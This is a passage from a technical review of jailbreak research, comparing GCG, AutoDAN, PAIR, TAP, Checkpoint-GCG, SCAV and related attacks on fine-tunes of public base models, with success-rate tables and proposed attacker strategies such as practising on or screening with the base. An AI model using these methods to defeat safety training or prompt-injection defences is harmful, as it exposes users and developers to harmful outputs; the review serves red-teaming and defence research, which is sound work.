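One likely reason is that GCG overfits to the model it runs on. Zou and colleagues tracked a suffix during a 500-step run on four open models. Its success against commercial models rose during the first half of the run and then fell, even though the loss on the open models did not get worse. A long search apparently fits the suffix to quirks that other models don't share. Tan and colleagues also ran GCG for 500 steps, so a shorter run might have transferred better. Several later attacks modify GCG to reduce this overfitting.

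AutoDAN's prompts transferred better than GCG's for seven of the eight bases, with Baichuan2 a near tie. This would make sense if AutoDAN's role-play prompts work through their meaning, which light fine-tuning hardly affects, while GCG's gibberish suffixes depend on the exact weights. However, AutoDAN also transferred best on the models it broke most easily. If nearly any well-written role-play works on a model, the ratio would be high even with prompts prepared on an unrelated model.

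Tan and colleagues also tried handwritten DAN prompts, which involve no optimization. These succeeded only 11.0% of the time on the DeepSeek fine-tunes, compared with 77.6% for AutoDAN prompts optimized on the base. So AutoDAN's search contributed a great deal, assuming its starting prompt was no better than the DAN prompts. It is unclear whether the search had to be run on DeepSeek's own chat model, because the comparison of matched and mismatched bases used GCG, not AutoDAN.

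Attack success depends more on the choice of base than on the attacker's level of access. The better of the two attacks for each base, run on that base, succeeds 51% to 78% of the time on fine-tunes of DeepSeek, Baichuan2 and the two Qwen models, but at most 25% of the time on fine-tunes of the Llama models and Gemma. Attacking DeepSeek's fine-tunes with access only to the base works better than attacking Llama-2-7b's fine-tunes with full access to them.

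All these rates also understate what a persistent attacker could achieve, because they count one finished prompt per request, and an attacker could prepare several on the base and send them in turn. In the 2023 GCG experiments, one suffix worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5, and trying four raised this to 86.6%. The increase could be smaller for fine-tunes of a known base, since suffixes from the same source may tend to fail on the same requests.

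### An ensemble that includes the base

Tan and colleagues list another attack, GCG-Ensemble, among those that use no knowledge of the base. It searches for a suffix on two models at once: Llama-2-7b-chat, which is one of the eight public bases, and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2. So when the target is a Llama-2-7b fine-tune, the attack uses the correct base and a related model.

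The results match this description. On AdvBench, GCG-Ensemble succeeded 40.2% of the time on the Llama-2-7b fine-tunes, compared with 24.4% for GCG run on the base alone, but only 0.6% of the time on the Llama-2-13b fine-tunes. On HarmBench, it beat ordinary GCG run on the target's own base only for Llama-2-7b (38.4% against 25.0%). It did worse on fine-tunes of the other seven bases, from a narrow loss on DeepSeek (23.6% against 25.2%) to a large one on Qwen2.5 (3.0% against 31.0%). Tan and colleagues attribute the good result on Llama-2-7b to the choice of source models, but still classify GCG-Ensemble as an attack without knowledge of the base.

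How GCG-Ensemble is classified affects any estimate of how much knowing the base helps an attacker. For the Llama-2-7b fine-tunes, it should count as an attack from the base, and the results then suggest that this knowledge helps an attacker nearly match full access. Counting it as an attack without that knowledge would wrongly suggest that an attacker can do nearly as well while ignoring the base. The other seven columns are a fairer test of GCG without the right base, and the success rate there on HarmBench was between 1.2% and 23.6%.

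Using an ensemble may also avoid most of GCG's loss in transfer. When a related model was added to the base, the attack reached 79% to 89% of the full-access rate on the Llama-2-7b fine-tunes, depending on the list of requests, compared with 37% to 51% for the base alone. A suffix that has to work on two related models probably relies less on the quirks of either. Only one base and one pair of sources were tested, so it's too early to say that adding a related model would help as much elsewhere.

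### The dispute over universal transfer

GCG became famous for transferring to models that seemed to have no connection with the source. Zou and colleagues tuned suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models, and tested them on commercial models with 388 new harmful requests. They also gave combined results, which count a request as a success if any of the suffixes works on it. (This is a different use of "ensemble" from Tan and colleagues', whose ensemble combines source models.)

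| Target | Request alone | One suffix, from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM-2 figures are generous, because the researchers generated eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

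Zou and colleagues suggested that the high success rates on OpenAI's models might be due to Vicuna's training on ChatGPT outputs. If so, the attack was prepared on a model that had learned to imitate ChatGPT's behaviour but did not share its weights. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because when the researchers compared source models, the suffix with the highest average success across a group of black-box models came from Llama models fine-tuned on Claude outputs.

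Meade and colleagues tested the broader claim on 13 open models. They tuned three suffixes on each combination of source models used in the original work. They judged answers with Llama-Guard, a classifier that labels them harmful or harmless, instead of searching for refusal phrases as the original work did. They also subtracted each model's rate of harmful answers without a suffix, so that a model with weak safety training wouldn't make the attack look effective.

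Transfer was inconsistent. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average effect was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7b-chat and one of the two Starling models. The researchers tested the suffixes on the same requests they had used to tune them, which should have made success easier. They reproduced the original transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They could not tell whether OpenAI had blocked these attacks in the meantime.

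The models that resisted had all gone through safety training with RLHF or a similar method. Models that had learned to refuse only from written examples were much easier to jailbreak, both directly and with suffixes from other models. If a company starts from a raw pretrained model and adds its own refusals using examples alone, an attacker might not need to know the base at all.

All the bases in the shared test bed are of the more resistant kind, because each had been through some form of reinforcement learning. Meade and colleagues found no source model whose suffixes transferred to Llama-2-7b-chat. Tan and colleagues found that about half of the successful GCG prompts from Llama-2-7b-chat also worked on its fine-tunes. The experiments differ in several ways, including the judge and the first study's use of universal suffixes. Together, though, they suggest that whether GCG prompts transfer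 to a well-trained model depends mostly on whether they were optimized on a closely related model.

### Starting from an earlier checkpoint

Attackers can also start a new search from what they found on an earlier model. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) explored this with an attack they call Checkpoint-GCG in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model is processing for someone else, such as an email it has to summarize. Developers can fine-tune a model to ignore such instructions, and this training produces a series of saved checkpoints between the undefended model and the finished one.

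Checkpoint-GCG runs GCG on an early checkpoint, where the defence is still weak. It uses the resulting suffix to start the search on the next checkpoint, and repeats this until it reaches the final model. Consecutive checkpoints have very similar weights, so a suffix that works on one should need only small changes to work on the next.

Checkpoint-GCG was far more effective than ordinary GCG, which starts from scratch. Ordinary GCG succeeded 6% of the time against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence called SecAlign. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded up to 96% of the time across the study's three SecAlign models, with 50 test cases for each. In a second test on the Llama model, with 20 cases that were more varied, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 80% and ordinary GCG on 15%. Both used the same total number of steps, so the advantage did not come from extra computation.

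Yang and colleagues also showed that an attacker who has both the undefended base and the finished model does not need the real checkpoints. They created 51 intermediate models by blending the two sets of weights in different proportions. The search for an attack suffix began on the base and moved gradually through these models towards the fine-tune. It succeeded in 18 of 20 cases, even though the fine-tuning was meant to prevent exactly this attack.

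It isn't entirely clear why the earlier suffix helps. Yang and colleagues cite previous work in which GCG did better when it started from a suffix that had succeeded on a different request. Part of the benefit may therefore come from starting with any effective suffix, whether or not it was tuned on an ancestor of the target. Comparing against ordinary GCG with the same number of steps doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

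The technique also requires the fine-tune's weights, so it doesn't help directly against a private model behind an API. In the closest test to that situation, Yang and colleagues used their defended version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a stand-in. They found a universal suffix on it and sent that suffix unchanged to Meta-SecAlign-8B, which Meta made by applying a newer version of the defence to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The suffix succeeded 63.9% of the time. A suffix from ordinary GCG on the same stand-in never succeeded, and neither did Checkpoint-GCG suffixes from Mistral and Qwen models.

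The successful transfer was between two models with similar bases and similar defences. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are close enough that Gao and colleagues' equality test sometimes failed to distinguish their 8B versions. This similarity may explain why the suffix transferred here, although Meade and colleagues saw no transfer between two sizes of Llama 2.

These results may not apply fully to jailbreaks. In the main experiments, the hidden instruction was to print a harmless word, so the attack had to overcome the model's training about whose instructions to follow rather than a refusal to produce harmful content. The models are also small by current standards. The most recent target in any of these GCG experiments, Meta-SecAlign-8B, is built on a base from 2024, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well GCG works on the leading models of 2026.

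## PAIR and TAP: query-only attacks on fine-tunes of a known base

PAIR and TAP send prompts to the target, read its replies and revise the prompts, so they work on a fine-tune behind an ordinary API whether or not the attacker knows its base. GCG and AutoDAN cannot run on a model that returns only text, so an attacker using them needs the public base. The success rates of PAIR and TAP are a baseline for measuring how much knowing the base helps. If an attacker can break a fine-tune with a few dozen queries, identifying its base is hardly worth the effort.

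### How PAIR revises a prompt

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). It automates what people do when they try to talk a chatbot round: they try one wording, read the refusal and try another. An attacker model writes the prompts, the target answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. The loop has four steps:

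1. The attacker model receives the harmful request and general instructions for its task, and writes a prompt.
2. The target answers the prompt.
3. The judge scores the prompt and the answer.
4. If the attempt failed, the attacker model receives the prompt, answer and score. It writes a short assessment of what to change, followed by a new prompt.

The loop stops at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds. The attacker model keeps the full history of attempts, but the target gets each prompt as a new conversation, so its earlier refusals can't influence its next answer.

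The instructions come in three versions, which steer the attacker model towards role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority. Role-play was the most effective and accounted for 82 of the 88 requests on which PAIR jailbroke Vicuna-13B.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel with three rounds each, which caps the attack at 90 queries per request. They chose many short conversations because most successes came in the first or second round. In very long conversations, the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. PAIR therefore succeeds more by trying many different openings than by revising each one.

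PAIR's success rate also depends on the attacker model. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did worst partly because it had more safety training than the other two.

### How TAP branches and prunes

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). PAIR follows each conversation in a single line, whereas TAP explores several revisions of each prompt and drops the weak ones. Each round works as follows:

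1. **Branch.** The attacker model writes several revisions of every prompt it still holds.
2. **Prune off-topic prompts.** An evaluator model deletes revisions that no longer ask for the same information as the original request.
3. **Query.** The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. **Prune low scores.** If there is no jailbreak, TAP keeps only the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

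In the main experiments, the attacker model wrote four revisions per prompt, TAP kept at most ten prompts per round, and the search ran for up to ten rounds. The target could therefore receive at most 340 queries, with 4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight. The average number of queries was far lower because most searches ended early and the off-topic check removed some prompts before they reached the target.

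Mehrotra and colleagues tested the two additions separately on GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on only 48%, even though they repeated the search up to 40 times per request and used more queries overall. Without the off-topic check, it succeeded on 72% and needed 55.4 queries. The test used 50 requests, so the drop from 84% to 72% is only six requests and could be chance, but the difference in queries is much clearer.

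*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) builds on TAP and describes it as a beam search, a standard technique that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step.

### Success rates on the original targets

On 100 requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna 88% of the time, Gemini Pro 73%, GPT-3.5 51% and GPT-4 48%. It did far worse against Llama-2-7b-chat (4%) and two early Claude models (3% and 0%). Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries on Vicuna and about 24 on GPT-4, whereas GCG evaluated around 256,000 candidate prompts per request.

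Mehrotra and colleagues then compared PAIR with TAP on 50 requests from AdvBench. The query counts are averages per request.

| Target | PAIR success | PAIR queries | TAP success | TAP queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
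| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

The two papers' success rates aren't directly comparable because they used different judges. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, which rarely passes a harmless answer but missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human annotators identified in a test sample, so their rates are probably too low. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4, which wrongly passed 13% of failed attempts. GPT-4 also guided the search, and a search that stops at the first reported success tends to stop on an answer the judge has wrongly passed. But Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled the answers by hand and found a similar pattern.

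All these targets date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models that could serve as attacker or target. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the two methods than for predicting how well either would work against a leading model in 2026.

The Llama-2-7b-chat row matters most here because that model is one of the eight public bases in the shared test bed. PAIR's success rate against it was 4% on JailbreakBench, 10% on the AdvBench requests in Chao and colleagues' experiments, and 0% in Mehrotra and colleagues' experiments. Chao and colleagues attribute such low rates to extensive safety fine-tuning.

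### Results on the public bases

Tan and colleagues ran PAIR and TAP on all eight public bases. The table shows the attack success rates on AdvBench, with GCG for comparison.

| Public base | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 4% | 0% | 45% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 2% | 0% | 24% |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 4% | 3% | 34% |
| Deepseek-7b-chat | 47% | 33% | 43% |
| Qwen-7b-chat | 41% | 19% | 48% |
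| Qwen2.5-7b-Instruct | 38% | 22% | 54% |
| Gemma-7b-it | 29% | 23% | 64% |
| Baichuan2-7b-Chat | 41% | 30% | 72% |

The rates on the other two lists of requests are within six percentage points of these for both PAIR and TAP. Both attacks almost always fail on the three Llama models, while PAIR succeeds between 29% and 47% of the time on the other five. On DeepSeek, PAIR does about as well as GCG does with full access to the weights. PAIR scores well above 20% on five of the eight models, although Tan and colleagues write that attacks without white-box access score below 20% on most models.

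PAIR also did better than TAP on every base, whereas Mehrotra and colleagues found TAP ahead on every target. The most likely reason is a difference in setup. In their appendix on baselines, Tan and colleagues give detailed settings for GCG, AutoDAN and most other attacks, but none for PAIR or TAP, not even the attacker model, evaluator or query limit. A weak evaluator would probably hurt TAP more than PAIR, because TAP also uses the scores to decide which prompts to delete. Without the settings, it's hard to tell whether the test bed measured these attacks at close to full strength.

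### Results on the fine-tunes

The latest version of the paper reports PAIR and TAP results for fine-tunes of only one base, Llama-2-7b-chat. PAIR scored 0% on all five fine-tunes. TAP scored 3% on the Dolly fine-tune, 5% on the GSM8K fine-tune, and 4% on the other three. Tan and colleagues describe these results as negligible "across all finetuned models".

That is accurate for these five models, but they all descend from one of the bases that PAIR and TAP could hardly break. TAP's 4% average on the fine-tunes matches the rate Mehrotra and colleagues found on Llama-2-7b-chat itself. The result mainly shows that fine-tunes can inherit their base's resistance to an attack as well as its weaknesses. It gives little reason to expect PAIR to fail on fine-tunes of Qwen or Baichuan2 too.

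The first version of the paper tested PAIR on the fine-tunes of four bases, with very different results. The table gives plain attack success rates, averaged over five fine-tunes in every column except the first.

| Public base | PAIR on the base | PAIR on the fine-tunes | GCG prompts from the base | AutoDAN prompts from the base | GCG with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0% | 0.0% | 25.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
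| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% | 38.8% |
| Deepseek-7b-chat | 47% | 67.0% | 23.0% | 86.6% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-7b-it | 29% | 34.4% | 13.4% | 36.2% | 36.0% |

In the text of that version, Tan and colleagues say that PAIR and the handwritten DAN prompts both perform poorly, with scores below 10% on most models. For PAIR, this is true of only two of the four bases. On the DeepSeek fine-tunes, PAIR succeeded almost three times as often as GCG prompts from the base, and more often than GCG with full access to the fine-tunes. On the Gemma fine-tunes, it roughly matched both AutoDAN from the base and GCG with full access.

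Tan and colleagues also concluded that knowledge of the base is essential, because attackers without it fail to produce prompts that reliably work. The Llama results fit this conclusion, but the DeepSeek and Gemma results don't. An attacker facing a DeepSeek fine-tune could have ignored the base and succeeded on two thirds of requests with PAIR. Knowing the base would have helped if the attacker had chosen AutoDAN, which reached 86.6%, but would have hurt if it had led them to choose GCG.

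Tan and colleagues dropped the DeepSeek and Gemma figures, probably because the latest version of their paper assumes a no-box attacker, which rules out PAIR and TAP. They moved both attacks to an appendix on black-box access, where the comparison covers only the Llama-2-7b fine-tunes. The reorganization is reasonable, but it leaves out the results least favourable to the paper's argument.

The differences between PAIR's success rates on the bases and on the fine-tunes are also hard to explain. Its rate was 20 percentage points higher on the DeepSeek fine-tunes than on DeepSeek's chat model, a gap too large to be chance if the settings were the same. Fine-tuning might have made the model easier to persuade without affecting its refusal of plain requests. GCG with full access also did better on the DeepSeek fine-tunes than on their base in the first version (50.4% against 41%), although the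 later HarmBench results show almost no gap. On Llama 3, PAIR's rate fell from 4% on the base to 0% on all five fine-tunes. Different settings in the two experiments could account for both changes in PAIR's rate.

### Whether the transfer success rate is a fair measure

Tan and colleagues label their results on fine-tunes as transfer success rates, which count a prompt only if it works on both the base and the fine-tune. This makes sense for a prompt that the attacker prepared on the base. But PAIR and TAP attack the fine-tune directly, so the attacker has no reason to care whether the same prompt also works on the base. If PAIR found prompts that worked on the fine-tune for 60 of 100 requests, and 20 of those prompts failed on the base, the transfer success rate would be 40%, even though the attacker had succeeded on 60 requests.

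The paper doesn't explain how the rule applies to attacks that don't use the base, and the researchers appear not to have applied it to them. PAIR's 67% on the DeepSeek fine-tunes is too high to be a true TSR, and its figures are identical in the first version's separate tables for TSR and plain success. In the latest version, TAP has a "TSR" of 3% to 5% on the fine-tunes, even though it never succeeded on the Llama-2-7b base on any of the three lists. These figures are almost certainly plain success rates too.

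The measure is mislabelled, but it doesn't seem to have put PAIR or TAP at a disadvantage. It can't explain PAIR's zeros on the Llama-2-7b fine-tunes, because the first version also lists the plain success rate there as zero.

Two other features of the comparison could matter more. PAIR stops when its own judge scores an answer as a success, but Tan and colleagues score the final answers with the HarmBench judge. If PAIR's judge is more lenient, PAIR will stop too early and submit prompts whose answers the HarmBench judge scores as failures. PAIR's standard settings also allow at most 90 attempts per request, while GCG evaluates about 256,000 candidates. A limit of 90 is realistic for an attack on a commercial service, but it means the gap between GCG and PAIR on Llama 2 reflects the amount of searching as well as the knowledge of the base.

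### Why neither algorithm uses the base

PAIR takes as inputs the harmful request, a limit on the number of rounds and a threshold for the judge. TAP takes the request and three numbers that set the size of the search. Everything else comes from the attacker model, the target and the judge or evaluator. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* expresses TAP's branching step in a compact form:

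new prompts = A(h(p), r(p))

Here A is the attacker model, p is a prompt that TAP has kept, h(p) is the history of attempts that led to p, and r(p) is the score of p. The history and the score both come from the target's replies, which are the only source of information about the target.

PAIR and TAP have no step that runs the base model, reads its hidden states or calculates its gradients, so they would proceed exactly as before if an attacker learned that a service runs on a fine-tune of Gemma. The attacker could mention Gemma in the attacker model's instructions, which might help if that model's training data described Gemma's weaknesses.

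This limits what we can learn from PAIR's results about the value of knowing the base. PAIR on a fine-tune and GCG on the base differ in search method, prompt style, number of attempts and access to the target. A cleaner experiment would measure the value of the base by running PAIR twice on the same fine-tune with the same query limit, once alone and once with help from the base.

### Practising on the base

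The simplest way to use the base in PAIR or TAP is to run the attack on it first. The attacker has a copy, so practice takes only computing time and the company sees none of the failed attempts. The attacker can then send the prompts that worked on the base to the fine-tune, either as finished attacks or as starting points for a shorter search. Using them as starting points resembles Checkpoint-GCG, although that attack needed the target's weights.

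The idea of using a substitute model to develop attacks is older than language models. Chao and colleagues point out that attackers of image classifiers sometimes train a substitute for a model they can't inspect, then transfer attacks from it. An attacker who knows the public base can use it as the substitute instead of training one.

How well this would work depends on how many prompts transfer from the base to the fine-tune. PAIR and TAP prompts transfer even between some models that have little in common. Of the PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna, 52% also worked on GPT-3.5 and 27% on GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think this is because the prompts work through their meaning, and models with similar training data have similar weaknesses. If so, a considerably higher share could transfer from a base to its own fine-tune.

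However, when Mehrotra and colleagues tried 136 TAP prompts and 99 PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo or Vicuna, none worked on Llama-2-7b-chat. Vicuna is a fine-tune of a raw Llama 2 model, so it is distantly related to Llama-2-7b-chat, but it lacks Meta's safety training. This supports the view that sharing raw pretrained weights isn't enough for attacks to transfer. An attacker facing a strongly resistant target probably needs to practise on a model that resists in the same way, such as a safety-trained public base.

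Practice on such a base might still produce very few prompts. PAIR broke Llama-2-7b-chat on only 4% of requests in the test bed, so even if every successful prompt transferred, the attack would break a fine-tune on only 4%. An attacker who runs the model locally could give PAIR thousands of attempts per request instead of 90, but it is unclear whether this would help. Chao and colleagues found diminishing returns from longer conversations, but they measured this on Vicuna, which is easy to break. Against a resistant base, more conversations with a better attacker model might help more than longer conversations.

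### Screening prompts before sending them

The attacker can also use the base as a filter. The attacker model writes a prompt, the local base answers it, and the attacker sends the prompt to the fine-tune only if it worked on the base. TAP already removes off-topic prompts before they reach the target, so this filter could be added at the same step. On GPT-4 Turbo, the off-topic check alone cut the average number of queries by more than half.

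The benefit depends on how often the base and the fine-tune agree. Let p be the share of prompts that work on the base. Let a be the chance that one of these also works on the fine-tune, and b the chance that a prompt which failed on the base works on the fine-tune anyway. Then the success rate per query is:

Without screening: p × a + (1 − p) × b

With screening: a

Screening helps whenever a is larger than b, and it helps most when p is small. The first version of *One Leak Away* gives enough figures to estimate a and b for AutoDAN on Gemma. AutoDAN's prompts are readable, like PAIR's, and they succeeded on 61% of requests on the base, 36.2% on the fine-tunes, and 35.0% on both. This makes a about 57% and b about 3%, so screening would have raised the success rate per query from 36% to 57%.

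If the same values of a and b applied to a base on which only 4% of prompts worked, screening would raise the success rate per query from about 5% to 57%. The attacker would need to write around 25 prompts for each one that passed, but would do this locally. These estimates are rough because the figures for Gemma come from separate tables, and because AutoDAN optimized its prompts on the base, which PAIR's attacker model would not do.

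Screening reduces the number of queries, but it doesn't by itself let the attacker break more requests. It also discards any prompt that would have worked only on the fine-tune, so a strict filter could hide a weakness introduced by the company's training. PAIR and TAP also learn from the target's refusals, and sending fewer prompts provides less of this feedback. A sensible compromise would be to rank prompts by the base's answers and still send a few that failed on it.

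No experiment by Chao, Mehrotra or Tan and their colleagues tests either combination on a fine-tune of a known base. Tan and colleagues ran PAIR on the bases and on the fine-tunes, but didn't pass prompts from one to the other. Their own attack has a variant that combines the base with queries to the fine-tune, but it uses a different search method, so its results don't show how much PAIR or TAP would gain. The existing test bed could be used to measure this. The DeepSeek and Gemma fine-tunes would be the most informative targets, because PAIR works on them often enough for an improvement to be measurable.

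## Attacks built to transfer, with the base as their source

PAIR and TAP don't use the public base. GCG does, but about half of the prompts that work on the base fail on the fine-tune. Several research groups had tried to fix GCG's poor transfer before Tan and colleagues built their test bed. Some changed the goal of the search, and others guided it with the source model's hidden states. An attacker who knows the public base can run any of these methods on it, and they should work well there because the base is so closely related to the target. Tan and colleagues tested this with seven of the methods, using the public base in place of each one's original source model.

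### Asking less of the answer

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer with a fixed affirmative phrase. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this goal is stricter than a jailbreak requires. A model that has stopped refusing might naturally begin another way, so part of the search goes toward forcing unnatural wording. The later tokens of the phrase also include formatting, which varies between models. Llama 3 and Gemma, for example, tend to use bold headings where Llama 2 uses plain ones. A suffix tuned to produce one model's formatting may not suit another.

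Tan and colleagues' method, Guiding-GCG, removes both requirements. The prompt specifies how the answer should begin, so the optimized tokens no longer have to produce that wording alone. GCG's loss then covers only the first two tokens of the opening instead of all of them.

The second change made a large difference to transfer in one test. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the source, counting the whole opening instead of its first two tokens lowered success on the source from 85% to 72%. It lowered the success of the same prompts on Llama-2-7b-chat from 21% to 2.5%, but their success on the less resistant Qwen2-7B-Instruct stayed at about 87%.

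### Steering hidden states

Two methods replace the affirmative phrase with a goal inside the model. The first, TUJA, takes its name from the title of its paper. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, gave 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to several chat models and compared the hidden states. In the Llama models the two groups formed separate clusters. Successful jailbreaks usually lay further from the harmful cluster, in the direction of the harmless one, than failed jailbreaks did. TUJA searches for a prompt that moves as far as possible in that direction:

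maximise (g(h(x)) − g(h(x₀))) · d

Here h(x) is the hidden state at the prompt's last token, x₀ is the original request, and g reduces a hidden state to the two dimensions along which the 200 prompts vary most. The vector d points from the centre of the harmful cluster to the centre of the harmless one. A prompt that moves too far may change the subject, so the search stops as soon as a judge confirms a jailbreak. The idea fits some models better than others. In Gemma-7b-it the clusters overlap, and the difference between them accounts for only 8% of the variation in the hidden states.

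The second method, SCAV (for Safety Concept Activation Vector), trains a linear probe to recognise harmful requests. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, estimate the probability that the model treats a request as malicious from its hidden state h:

P(h) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The training sets the weights w and the constant b. On Llama 2 and Vicuna, the probe was more than 95% accurate from about the tenth layer onwards. To write a prompt, SCAV minimises

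P(h_S) × ‖h_S − h‖

where h_S is the last-layer hidden state once the attack text has been added to the request. The first factor rewards prompts that look harmless to the probe. The second keeps the hidden state close to the original, because large changes tend to produce useless answers. Xu and colleagues solve this with AutoDAN's genetic search, whereas Tan and colleagues ran TUJA with GCG's gradient search.

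SCAV also has a version that edits the hidden states directly. This version produced the paper's headline figure, an average success rate above 99% on seven open models, counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. But the attacker must run the target model to edit its hidden states, so that figure doesn't apply to a fine-tune behind an API.

### Suppressing refusal and changing the gradients

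DSN and IRIS keep GCG's search but penalise refusal as well as rewarding agreement. DSN ("Don't Say No"), by Zhou, Lou and colleagues, lowers the probability of typical refusal phrases. IRIS, by Huang, Shah and colleagues, reduces hidden-state activity along a direction associated with refusing.

LSGM-LILA, by Li, Guo and colleagues, borrows two techniques from attacks on image classifiers in an attempt to make GCG's gradients better at predicting which token swaps will help. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that passes through the network, so gradients travel back along two routes, one through the layer's own calculations and one straight along the total. LSGM gives less weight to the first route. LILA uses the hidden states at a middle layer to guide the choice of tokens.

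### Drawing attention away from harmful words

PIF (Perceived-importance Flatten) adds no suffix. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each word contributes to a model's reading of a request's intent by deleting the word and recording the change. In one example on Llama-2-7b-chat, the two words that made the request harmful accounted for 58% of the total. When a GCG suffix was added, the suffix accounted for 63%. On Llama-2-13b-chat, the same suffix accounted for only 35%, and the model refused.

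Lin and colleagues concluded that long optimized additions overfit the source model. Their attack, PIF, instead replaces neutral words in the request with near-synonyms, choosing the swaps that most change the source model's interpretation of the intent. It rejects swaps that change the sentence's meaning too much.

### Results on the fine-tunes

The table gives each method's transfer success rate, in percent, on the AdvBench requests, averaged over five fine-tunes of each base. It includes GCG and AutoDAN, also run on the base, for comparison.

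| Public base | GCG | AutoDAN | Guiding-GCG | TUJA | SCAV | IRIS | DSN | LSGM-LILA | PIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 24.4 | 6.2 | 28.8 | 24.8 | 28.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-13b | 9.4 | 2.8 | 22.4 | 20.6 | 26.2 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 18.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8b | 12.4 | 19.4 | 29.4 | 28.6 | 36.8 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | 17.2 | 78.6 | 34.0 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 35.0 | 35.4 | 14.6 | 25.2 |
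| Qwen | 17.8 | 52.4 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 53.8 | 20.2 | 28.8 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 30.0 | 60.6 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 65.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 | 30.4 | 21.2 |
| Gemma | 24.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 42.6 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 8.0 | 12.6 |
| Baichuan2 | 39.6 | 50.4 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 70.8 | 42.4 | 38.6 | 36.4 | 22.4 |

SCAV did best of the seven attacks on every base except Llama-2-7b, where Guiding-GCG led by less than a percentage point. On HarmBench and MaliciousInstruct, SCAV again led on seven of the eight bases. On five of the eight bases, SCAV using only the base did at least as well as GCG with full access to the fine-tunes. On DeepSeek's fine-tunes, SCAV scored 76.4% and GCG 43.8%.

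SCAV and AutoDAN share a search method, so comparing them shows roughly what SCAV's use of hidden states adds. It added little or nothing on DeepSeek and the two Qwen models, but the TSR rose from 6.2% with AutoDAN to 28.0% with SCAV on Llama-2-7b, and from 2.8% to 26.2% on Llama-2-13b. TUJA and GCG form a similar pair. TUJA roughly doubled GCG's rate on Llama-2-13b, Llama-3-8b and DeepSeek, but their rates were within three points on four of the other five bases.

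Guiding-GCG beat GCG on all eight bases, by 3 to 17 points. With only 100 requests, the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the lead on every base probably isn't. LSGM-LILA did slightly worse than GCG on average.

TSR excludes prompts that work on a fine-tune but not on its base. PIF failed completely on the three Llama bases, so its TSR on the Llama fine-tunes is zero.

### Stronger attacks on the base

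Most of these methods are much stronger than GCG on the base. The next table shows how much of that strength transferred to the fine-tunes. The last column sums the results for all eight bases before dividing, so a base counts for more if the attack often succeeds on it.

| Method | Success on Llama-2-7b-chat | TSR on its fine-tunes | Conditional transfer rate | Conditional rate, all eight bases |
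|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 45% | 24.4% | 54% | 46% |
| AutoDAN | 18% | 6.2% | 34% | 63% |
| Guiding-GCG | 67% | 28.8% | 43% | 46% |
| TUJA | 66% | 24.8% | 38% | 42% |
| SCAV | 52% | 28.0% | 54% | 68% |
| IRIS | 41% | 21.6% | 53% | 44% |
| DSN | 40% | 22.0% | 55% | 44% |
| LSGM-LILA | 62% | 16.0% | 26% | 43% |
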